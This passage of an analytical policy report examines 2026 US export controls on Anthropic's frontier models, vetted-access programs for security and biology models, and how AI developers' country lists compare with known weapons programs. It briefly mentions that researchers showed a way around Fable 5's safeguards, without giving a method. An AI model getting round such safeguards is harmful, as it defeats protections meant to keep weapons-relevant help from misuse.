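Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July, saying that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but BIS does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter. This may be a sufficient answer for section 744.22(b). It does not obviously settle the members' question about section 4817, because the process they cited concerns how the government identifies a technology, whatever form the control later takes.

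Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassey had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler told the committee, attributing the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had carried out that evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI, which, by Anthropic's account, later praised both the old and the new safeguards. CAISI could have thought both that the safeguards were strong and that the remaining risk was too high, but the government has not published an assessment showing this.

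Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler told the committee that AI companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they stayed outside the voluntary process. BIS was defending an order that covered all foreign nationals while neglecting its export blacklist, the tool it has for naming particular foreign adversaries. It had added no organization to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 by one think tank's count.

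Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to overturn the order and indicated that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion is an American company that makes legal software and has employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, and that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act.

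Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with no order to strike down. No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the government can repeat its argument that remote access is an export.

### Reactions abroad

Foreign governments cared less about how long the order lasted than about learning that Washington could issue it. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. From an American perspective, the R Street Institute thought the order drew attention to the danger of relying on US suppliers, even as the administration was trying to sell American AI around the world.

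The order may also have affected the people who build the models. For two weeks, Anthropic could not lawfully let foreign researchers of any nationality on its staff use its best models without a license. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. If so, it would have helped Chinese AI, although it was aimed at Chinese military intelligence.

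Singapore's government was calmer. Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, asked how the country would secure access to frontier models against further American restrictions, and how far behind the frontier it could accept falling. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI (2026)) said in a written answer on July 7 that frontier models help with uses such as advanced research and cybersecurity, which make up a small part of Singapore's demand for AI. It considered the models already available to be good enough for most other purposes.

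The ministry expected export controls and geopolitics to continue to affect access for the foreseeable future, and planned to work with several providers. This would protect Singapore from an order against one company, such as the June order, which left OpenAI's models available. It would help much less if the US government restricted all American developers, and the ministry did not say whether its providers would include any from other countries. It also gave no figure for how far Singapore could acceptably fall behind.

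## Access to restricted models by vetted customer, April to December 2026

In April 2026, two months before the Commerce Department approved users of Mythos 5 by name, Anthropic offered its strongest model, Mythos Preview, only to organizations it had selected one at a time. It restricted access because the model was very good at finding flaws in software and Anthropic had no safeguards strong enough to stop attackers from misusing it. OpenAI soon placed similar limits on a biology model. Customers in supported countries could still buy most of either company's products, but they needed separate approval for the models most useful to hackers and weapons builders.

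### Anthropic's choice of Mythos partners

In April Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, all based in the United States. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Within two months, the partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own code and in open-source code.

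On June 2 Anthropic extended the program, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these organizations' code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These criteria do not mention nationality, though they favor very large suppliers, most of which are in rich countries. Anthropic announced the expansion after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government.

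The new members included Samsung and NATO, according to a Financial Times report cited by 9to5Mac (2026). Business Today (2026) listed India among the countries. Stockopedia's *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says* reports that the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a South Korean government body, had also joined. The agency therefore had access to a model that most American companies could not use.

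### The removal of SK Telecom

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, joined in the same expansion but lost access within days. Edaily reported that it was still testing Mythos before using it in its services. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which draws on reporting by Wired, the White House asked Anthropic to remove the company over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately. Officials had not yet threatened export controls. The June 12 order followed a separate dispute about Fable 5's safeguards.

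No published country or ownership rule explains the removal. Anthropic serves South Korea, the diffusion rule had put the country in its top tier, and SK Telecom belongs to a Korean group. SK Telecom earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there. It owned about 6.6 percent of the state-owned carrier China Unicom but sold those shares in 2009. It still reports an investment of about $17 million in a joint venture the two companies formed in 2004. SK Telecom told a Korean newspaper that it has no ties to China. It does have some, but the known ties are small for a national carrier.

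Tom's Hardware suggests that the concern was about the parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. But the group's chip maker, SK hynix, received Mythos access in the same expansion, and Tom's Hardware mentions no request to remove it. If the concern was business in China, SK hynix would have been the more obvious company to exclude. The White House may have had intelligence it did not publish, or it may consider a phone network more sensitive than a chip factory, but officials excluded a company from an allied country without pointing to any rule it had broken.

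### The government and GPT-5.6

In late June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the request of two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. About 20 government-approved organizations took part in the limited launch, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

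Accounts differ on who chose the customers. OpenAI's announcement described "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI chose them and sent officials the names. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration approved customers case by case, and that its criteria were unclear. It says the purpose was to let US intelligence agencies identify threats before malicious actors and "rogue foreign governments" could get the technology, but does not specify which governments the administration had in mind.

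On June 2, President Trump ordered a voluntary testing process that was to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before its wider release. As Fortune (2026) describes it, the order concerns when officials see a model and does not address which countries' citizens may use it afterwards.

*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the wider launch of GPT-5.6 after technical testing and talks with OpenAI, which scheduled it for July 9. After the launch, OpenAI's list of supported countries again determined where people could use the model. Customers had needed individual approval for two weeks, whereas Anthropic has kept that requirement for every Mythos model so far.

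### Verification for security work

Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is available to security teams and life scientists vetted through two verification programs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The security program loosens a model's filters against hacking requests for approved users. In October Anthropic divided the program into three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

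Individuals and organizations can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, which covers work such as analyzing malware. Red Team Access lets up to 75 people in an organization write attack code and run authorized break-in tests. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Applicants must show a government-issued photo ID, and organizations must also give a business registration number. For the two higher tiers, an organization must attest that it runs background checks and show that its team does this kind of work professionally.

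The program's rules don't list any countries, but an applicant still needs an Anthropic account and so has to be in a supported place. Anthropic accepts either a passport or a driver's license, and only the passport would show the applicant's nationality.

Government teams can apply for Red Team Access, and the rules do not specify which governments qualify. Under these rules, a team from the United Arab Emirates applies on the same terms as a British one, even though Anthropic has linked Emirati officials to an influence operation that used Claude. Anthropic reviews every top-tier application with the US government, so both teams would presumably have to satisfy US officials as well to gain access at that tier.

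Anthropic also requires approved customers to use the program only for their own organization's security, unless it approves a particular service. It does not yet approve products that let outside customers prompt the model. These rules at least forbid approved customers from joining the resellers that supply Claude to users in China.

OpenAI's equivalent, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, is named Daybreak in OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*. Applicants describe their organization and the defensive work they plan, and OpenAI checks a government-issued ID. As of August 2026, the terms prohibited assistance to "any sanctioned entities or identified malicious cyber actors". Unlike a country list, this rule can exclude a sanctioned company in a country that OpenAI serves.

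Those terms also made the customer responsible for everything done with its login credentials. If someone misused those credentials and a third party sued, the customer had to cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on liability. A large bank can accept that risk more easily than a small security firm in Nairobi, so the terms may exclude some customers from poorer countries without mentioning any country.

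### Verification for biology

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026 and at first limited it to qualified business customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). In June, according to Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI opened the preview to eligible organizations worldwide. The full release followed in September. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure setting.

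OpenAI offers two levels of access. Rosalind Discovery covers everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, under stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology and requires a further review. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes an academic plan with free seats, available only to labs at US universities. Other institutions need an Enterprise or Business agreement.

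In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, which describes a related program, OpenAI invites teams anywhere in the world to apply for sponsored access if they are building defenses against biological threats. For government health and biodefense work, however, it offers the model to "select U.S. government and allied partners". The word "allied" is the closest these programs' rules come to sorting governments politically, but OpenAI does not list the allies.

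In late August, Anthropic was still blocking professional biology questions on its Fable models and limiting biologists to the less capable Opus models. It was setting up a program with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. By November, researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

Some programs combine vetting with a country rule. Anthropic's AI for Science program, which gives researchers credits to spend on its models, has required a biosecurity review and excluded applicants from countries including China, Russia and Iran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*. A malaria researcher in Tehran would therefore have been ineligible, even if the project was harmless.

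| Program | Who can apply | Country condition in the program's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Organizations whose software very many people depend on | None; the first named partners were all American |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Organizations, and individuals for the lowest tier | None |
| Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Organizations and individuals in security work | None, but no help to sanctioned entities |
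| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Organizations with a business agreement | United States only until June 2026 |
| Rosalind Academic Plan (OpenAI) | University labs | United States only |
| Rosalind Biodefense (OpenAI) | Teams building defenses against biological threats | None |
| AI for Science (Anthropic) | Researchers with a scientific project | No applicants from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries |

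Nationality has mostly affected who gets access first. Americans got access to Mythos Preview first, and to GPT-Rosalind about seven weeks before anyone else. When the government partly lifted its June order, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations before others. Such a delay can matter in cybersecurity, because a company that can scan its code two months early can fix flaws before attackers find them. It matters less if other AI companies catch up quickly, and in June Anthropic expected many of them to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

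These vetted-access programs are evidence against the claim that supported-country lists decide which states' weapons programs count. Anthropic and OpenAI require laboratories in Paris, Delhi and Islamabad to apply for their strongest biology models. A developer that considered every weapons program in a supported country harmless could sell to any laboratory there. The lists still exclude laboratories in Tehran and Pyongyang before any review, so the claim holds up better for unsupported countries than for supported ones.

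### A biology lab in India and one in Pakistan

Two hypothetical university labs, one in Pune and one in Lahore, study how bird flu spreads among poultry. Both want to use a model to help analyze virus genomes and plan experiments.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all serve India and Pakistan, so their country restrictions apply equally to the two labs. Each lab can open an ordinary account without explaining its research, but so can a nearby military laboratory. However, ordinary accounts have strict biology filters, and Anthropic blocks Fable from answering the labs' professional questions.

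For GPT-Rosalind, each university would need a business agreement with OpenAI. An authorized university representative would then describe the research and its intended uses, and OpenAI would decide between Discovery and Research access. A lab in Ohio doing the same work could apply for the academic plan instead. The Pune and Lahore labs might get free access through the biodefense program if they were building, say, an early-warning system for outbreaks. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* asks applicants about biosecurity, access controls and how they will share their results.

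With vetting, OpenAI could accept the poultry lab in Lahore and refuse the military laboratory nearby, or refuse a careless lab in Pune. It could also give a lab the weaker version of the model and reconsider later. A country list can only allow or refuse a whole country, so each decision applies to tens or hundreds of millions of people.

Vetting is much less useful against a government that hides weapons work inside real research. People like the chikungunya researchers or Biopreparat's scientists could pass an identity check and describe their research honestly. To refuse them, a reviewer would need to know what their government intended, and the US government is far more likely than a software company to have that information.

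This makes the US government's role in vetting understandable, but it also allows nationality to influence the decision again. BIS marks Pakistan as a country of concern for weapons technology. No published rule for GPT-Rosalind or Anthropic's security program requires reviewers to treat a Pakistani lab more strictly than an Indian one, but a cautious reviewer might do so anyway.

### Responsibility for a refusal

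A country list is crude, but anyone can read it. If OpenAI removed Pakistan from its list tomorrow, journalists and Pakistani officials would notice within hours and ask why. OpenAI might not give a good answer, but it would clearly be responsible for the decision.

OpenAI tells biodefense applicants that it receives too many proposals to give detailed feedback on those it rejects, though they may revise and resubmit. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its security program reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Under either process, the Lahore lab would not learn whether it was rejected because of its security, its research or its location. The companies do not publish individual decisions, so hardly anyone else would know of the rejection, and the lab could not compare its result with the Pune lab's.

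Government involvement makes it even harder to establish who is responsible. Anthropic removed SK Telecom at the White House's request, and the public learned the reason from anonymous accounts. SK Telecom, a large company, could respond through the press, but a university lab probably could not.

Developers could fix part of this without revealing their security methods. They could publish how many applications they receive and reject from each country, and tell rejected applicants whether a government had asked for the refusal. If labs in Pakistan were rejected far more often than similar labs in India, outsiders could ask whether the reviewers were applying their own country list.

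## Comparing the country lists with known weapons programs

If the companies' country lists work as lists of adversary weapons programs, they should roughly match what outsiders know about such programs. Checking this requires deciding which states have programs, which is much harder for biological and chemical weapons than for nuclear ones.

### Which states have programs

There is little dispute about the nine nuclear-armed states, although Israel has never confirmed its arsenal.

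Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the treaty banning biological weapons has no independent inspection body, so outsiders depend largely on what governments say about one another. This comparison uses the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers events in 2024. Anthropic also relied on it in its February 2026 Risk Report.

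The department defines a state biological warfare program as "a leadership-approved effort" to acquire, develop, modify, produce or keep biological agents for possible use as weapons. It assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs. It is less sure about China. It believes China had a program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and Chinese military medical institutions still study toxins with possible weapons uses. The department believes Iran still intends to research biological weapons and could turn legitimate research into a capability to make lethal agents. It does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to maintain that option, so Iran may not meet the department's definition of a program.

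Findings on chemical weapons appear in a separate report. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the department faulted Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria that year. *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons* (Bruce, 2025) reports that the department added Sudan in May 2025, after determining that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in 2024. These findings vary in seriousness. The department accuses Myanmar mainly of never declaring an old program, but it accuses Sudan and Russia of recent use.

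These findings are one government's judgments, mostly about its rivals. The State Department also includes a chapter on the United States, which it finds in compliance with every arms control obligation. A compliance report can only cover violations of commitments a state has made. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their nuclear weapons do not violate it. Egypt has not joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, and Israel has signed but not ratified it, according to FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank. Neither country could therefore appear among the chemical findings, even if it has chemical weapons. North Korea has not joined that treaty either, although the State Department says in its biological chapter that North Korea has used sprayers and poison pens to deliver chemical weapons.

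The evidence is also hard to check, since the department keeps some findings in classified annexes. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that an earlier edition offered little evidence. Other governments support parts of the case against Russia. Britain reported in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that it and four other European states had determined that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in prison with the toxin epibatidine. The OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, has repeatedly confirmed chemical agents in munitions from the front lines in Ukraine, according to the United States (2025). SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, likewise treats Syria and Russia as the main compliance problems, but calls the reports from Sudan allegations.

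### The states and the lists

The table lists the nine nuclear-armed states and the states that the US government has faulted or suspected over biological or chemical weapons, for a total of 13. The tiers come from the rescinded AI diffusion rule. Anthropic's list dates from April 2026, and the other two companies' lists date from June 2026.

| State | Program or suspicion | Diffusion tier | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
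|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear | Top | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Nuclear | Top | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Nuclear | Top | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Nuclear | Middle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | Nuclear, unconfirmed by its government | Middle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pakistan | Nuclear | Middle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Nuclear; biological concerns | Bottom | No | No | No |
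| North Korea | Nuclear; biological program | Bottom | No | No | No |
| Russia | Nuclear; biological program; chemical violations | Bottom | No | No | No |
| Iran | Biological concerns; chemical violations | Bottom | No | No | No |
| Syria | Chemical violations, under the Assad government | Bottom | No | No | No |
| Myanmar | Chemical violation, as of 2022 | Bottom | Yes | No | No |
| Sudan | Chemical weapons use in 2024, which it denies | Bottom | Yes | No | Yes |

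### Two shares

Two percentages summarize the table. The first is how many of the states with weapons programs a company refuses, and the second is how many of the states it refuses have such programs. Both would be high for a good list of weapons programs. The next table gives the first percentage under several definitions of a program, and its last row gives the second.

| Count | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
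|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states refused | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| States with biological findings or concerns refused | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| States with chemical findings refused | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| All states with programs refused | 5 of 13 (38%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Refused states that have programs | 5 of 8 (63%) | 7 of 21 (33%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |

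The overlap is far greater than would be expected by chance. Eight states picked at random from the 193 UN members would include an average of about 0.5 states with a program, but the eight states OpenAI refuses include five. A random list as long as Anthropic's would include an average of 1.4, but Anthropic's includes seven.

The biological row best supports the de facto list claim. All three companies refuse every state in the State Department's biological chapter, and AI developers worry most about biological weapons. Anthropic also refuses all seven states that the US government has faulted over either biological or chemical weapons. These overlaps show that the lists bear some relation to weapons programs.

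But a country's US arms embargo status predicts whether the companies refuse it better than its weapons programs do. All eight states that OpenAI refuses were in the bottom tier of the diffusion rule, a tier that BIS took from the US arms embargoes. So were all nine that Google refuses and 18 of the 21 that Anthropic refuses, the exceptions being Ethiopia, Mali and Yemen. All three companies serve Iraq, Lebanon and Haiti despite their embargoes.

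The companies refuse all four states that have a nuclear program and appear on the US foreign-adversary list. A defender of the claim could therefore object that the nuclear row is unfair, since the claim concerns adversary programs and nobody expected an American company to refuse Britain. But restricting the comparison in this way assumes the answer, because it starts from a decision about which governments are adversaries and leaves no role for the company lists in making that decision.

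### Sudan, Syria and Pakistan

China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are poor tests of the claim, because almost any theory predicts that American companies would refuse them. States where hostility, sanctions and weapons programs do not all occur together, such as Cuba and Belarus, are more useful. All three companies refuse both countries, and the State Department accuses neither of having a chemical or biological weapons program.

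Sudan is the opposite case. The United States imposed a first round of sanctions over chemical weapons in June 2025. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) describes a news investigation that found strong evidence that the army had used chlorine gas, and a Sudanese government committee that found none. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026), the United States asked Sudan to declare any chemical munitions and production facilities. According to Baker McKenzie's *Additional Sanctions on Sudan*, the State Department added sanctions in summer 2026 because Sudan had not met the conditions set by US law.

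In June 2026, more than a year after the US first found that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons, OpenAI and Google both listed Sudan as a supported country. If their lists followed accusations about weapons, Sudan would be among the first countries removed. Sanctions law explains the outcome better. The 2025 measures restricted exports to Sudan and its access to US government credit, and BIS has generally not treated access to a cloud service as an export. Anthropic refuses Sudan, but it also refuses South Sudan, Ethiopia and Somalia, so its reason may be unrelated to the alleged chlorine attacks.

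Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the Syrian government that replaced Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 has made important progress in cleaning up his chemical weapons program. In the spring and early summer of 2026, all three companies still refused Syria, which was on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism until August. If the companies now add Syria within a few months, the timing will suggest that they were waiting for a change in its legal status rather than for progress on its weapons program.

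All three companies serve Pakistan, even though its missile program worries the US government. In December 2024 the United States sanctioned the state body that runs Pakistan's long-range missile program, and a senior White House official called the country's missile work an emerging threat to the United States. OpenAI's list still included Pakistan a year and a half later.

### Did crossing a threshold change a list?

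If the lists were a response to dangerous capabilities, a company should revise its list when its models become more dangerous. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower weapons threshold. The safeguards included filters and stronger security against theft, but Anthropic did not announce that it was removing any country from its list.

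Fifteen weeks later Anthropic announced its ownership rule. Anthropic gave other reasons for the rule and did not limit it to its stronger models, although the timing might suggest a connection. The announcement ends with the hope that AI will serve "US and allied strategic interests", a political aim that would make sense however capable the models were.

This test is not completely fair, because the lower threshold concerns people with a basic technical education, and a model that helps them gives a developer no new reason to refuse a government. The stronger models of 2026 are a better test because Anthropic thinks they could help well-resourced teams. Anthropic responded to those models by vetting customers rather than removing countries from its list.

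The other companies' lists have stayed the same or grown. OpenAI first treated a product as highly capable in biology in July 2025, but its list was about the same length a year earlier and a year later. Google's list gained Albania between September 2024 and September 2025, according to *Available regions*, while its models were improving quickly.

Google's early list also shows that a company can leave out a country without regarding it as an adversary. In *Generative AI SDK from Greece*, a thread on a Google forum, dimale17 found that code for reaching Google's models worked in India but failed in Greece. A later reply said that Google had just announced availability in the European Economic Area and Britain. So for a while, Google offered this service in India but not in Britain or France, although all three have nuclear weapons.

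One restriction, the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, did follow directly from what a model could do. It came after researchers showed a way around Fable's safeguards. But the US government imposed it because of concerns about hacking, and it covered all foreign nationals.

### Weak and strong models

A small model that can barely summarize an article is no use to a weapons program, so a company that excluded countries over weapons concerns could offer its weakest models everywhere and restrict only its strongest.

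None of the three companies limits its country restrictions to its most capable models. OpenAI uses the same country list for every model in its API. Anthropic offers the free version of its chatbot only in the same regions as the paid one. According to Mintlify's *Google AI Studio*, Google's developer site offers models ranging from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemma 3 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, and the same country list covers the whole site. Google also publishes Gemma's weights, so someone in Minsk can run a downloaded copy instead, and refusing to serve such a model in Belarus does nothing to slow a weapons program.

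A developer might use the same country list for all its models for administrative and legal reasons. A single list is cheaper to run than one for each model, and a company that must refuse Iran because of an embargo has to refuse it for small models too. A developer might also think that vetting users in Russia is not worthwhile for a weak model with no filters. These reasons are sensible, but they support the view that the lists are mostly about something other than weapons.

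Google's checks are also looser than one would expect if weapons were the main worry. On Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers, Google applies its country restrictions to the location of the computer, not the user. A user in a restricted country would presumably pass the check if their session ran on a computer in Iowa.

Companies vet customers before giving them access to strong models. Customers in countries on the list may open an account, but they must apply separately for a model that could help someone develop a weapon. Of the three companies, OpenAI has come closest to using a country list for a dangerous model. It briefly restricted GPT-Rosalind to American customers, which excluded all other countries, including Britain and Canada.

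### American and allied weapons programs

The companies also work directly with the parts of the US government that build and use weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide a model to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb and still works on American warheads, for research that included nuclear security. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic has also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US stockpile, on a filter that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons.

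These arrangements show that the companies see American nuclear institutions as partners, whereas a safety framework that refers to "state programs" would, read literally, include Los Alamos. The arrangements do not show that the companies help design warheads. The Anthropic project is meant to keep nuclear knowledge from spreading, and Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 because it refused to permit two military uses.

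Allies also get some special access. NATO reportedly has access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI offers its biology model to "allied partners" for biodefense. Neither company has published a rule giving allied weapons laboratories special access, and no such laboratory is known to be in either program.

A British warhead designer and a Pakistani one with ordinary accounts face the same filters on nuclear, chemical and biological questions, and the companies' general terms forbid both from using the model to build such weapons. Serving Pakistan therefore does not mean that a developer considers the country's nuclear program harmless.

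The country lists separate places where people can open an account from places where they cannot. The companies treat weapons institutions most favorably through government contracts and special partnerships, for which Los Alamos qualifies and a laboratory in Islamabad almost certainly does not. These agreements are therefore better evidence than the country lists of whose weapons programs the companies trust.

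### The case that the lists decide

The evidence is consistent with three interpretations of the lists. Company statements are closer to one or another, but no published author appears to have argued that any of them fully explains the lists, so the arguments below are this report's own analysis.

On the first reading, the country lists set which states' weapons programs count, as the de facto list claim holds. The best argument for this reading is practical, since a country list keeps a scientist in Pyongyang from opening an account, which a capability threshold has never done.

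There may also be a feedback effect. Companies find more misuse in accounts from refused countries because they scrutinize those accounts more closely, and the findings then appear in misuse reports as proof that these countries are dangerous. If so, a company's own files could gradually come to list a country as having a weapons problem when the company first excluded it for legal reasons.

This last argument is worth taking seriously, but it is speculative, and two cases that Anthropic has published are partial evidence against it. In the Emirati case, Anthropic reported on officials of a country it serves. In the toxin case, its worry about the research did not come from its country list.

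The claim also requires a case in which being on a list changed someone's opinion of a program, and no such case is public. OpenAI and Google serve Sudan, but the State Department did not drop its chemical weapons accusation, and neither company has suggested that Sudanese chemical weapons are not a concern. A narrower claim is probably true, which is that a weapons laboratory that obeys the rules in a refused country gets no service and no chance to explain itself, whatever its work is.

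### The case for sanctions, law and competition

The second reading is that the lists come from sanctions, legal caution and commercial rivalry, and provide little information about weapons. This explains why Cuba, Belarus and Sudan are on the lists, and why Gemma 3 1B is unavailable in the same places as much larger models.

Two hypothetical cases support the view that weapons of mass destruction don't determine whether Anthropic serves China. If the State Department cleared China of every biological weapons concern, Anthropic's published reasons for refusing Chinese companies would all still apply, because Beijing could still compel the companies to cooperate, and they could still copy Anthropic's models and might still supply the army. If China kept all its nuclear weapons but became a democracy and an American ally, Anthropic would presumably serve it, as it serves France.

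However, competition explains China's exclusion much better than Russia's. Russian AI companies are not serious rivals to OpenAI or Google, and US sanctions explain only part of Russia's exclusion. Some combination of sanctions risk, the war in Ukraine and Russian hacking seems a more likely reason. The second reading is several explanations, and its defenders can too easily switch to another when one does not fit a country.

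Its other weakness is that some sanctions are themselves a response to weapons programs. The United States has sanctioned North Korea and Iran for decades, in large part because of their nuclear and missile work. The U.S. State Department also describes sanctions on Russian government bodies associated with chemical and biological weapons. A company that copies US sanctions therefore copies some judgments about weapons, even if nobody at the company considers weapons. This probably explains much of the overlap in the table.

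That is a concession, but it does not establish the first reading. If a company refuses access to North Korea because the US government sanctions the country over nuclear weapons, the government has decided that the program counts, and the company has only followed that decision. This second reading has the most evidence for the countries in the table.

### The case for safeguards on every user

On the third reading, a user's country hardly matters, because protection comes mainly from the filters and monitoring that apply to everyone. OpenAI came close to this view when it defended its sales to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore by saying that nationality alone should not decide access. A filter that blocks help with making a virus more transmissible works against a Russian military institute, a Pakistani one and a lone extremist in Ohio, even if they hide their locations. It also works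 against undiscovered weapons programs, which a list of known programs would miss.

The State Department's account of Iran gives this reading some support. American intelligence agencies have monitored Iranian biological research for more than 30 years, and the department still finds it difficult to distinguish some permitted medical research from prohibited work. If the US government cannot reliably tell which Iranian projects are weapons projects, a software company is unlikely to do better, though it can recognize a dangerous request.

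State weapons programs employ experts, the people these filters are least likely to stop, as the toxin cases at Anthropic showed. Filters strict enough to stop them would also stop vaccine researchers, so developers vet researchers and give approved ones fewer restrictions. Someone then has to decide whether a government laboratory in Lahore, Haifa or Porton Down qualifies, since a filter cannot make that decision.

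Filters also do not cover models that anyone can download. The State Department judges that China can probably use "publicly available" AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons, but probably still needs Western innovation for complex scientific equipment. If so, a Chinese program would not need an account with an American AI company, and export controls on laboratory equipment may slow it more than any restriction on a chatbot. The department also notes that Russia and North Korea signed a treaty in 2024 that covers cooperation in biology and artificial intelligence, so North Korea may be able to get help from Russia.

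The universal safeguards are therefore the best option for ordinary accounts, where developers know little about the user. They suit the strongest biology models less well, because the customers with the best reasons for removing the filters have much the same skills as the people a state would hire to build a weapon.
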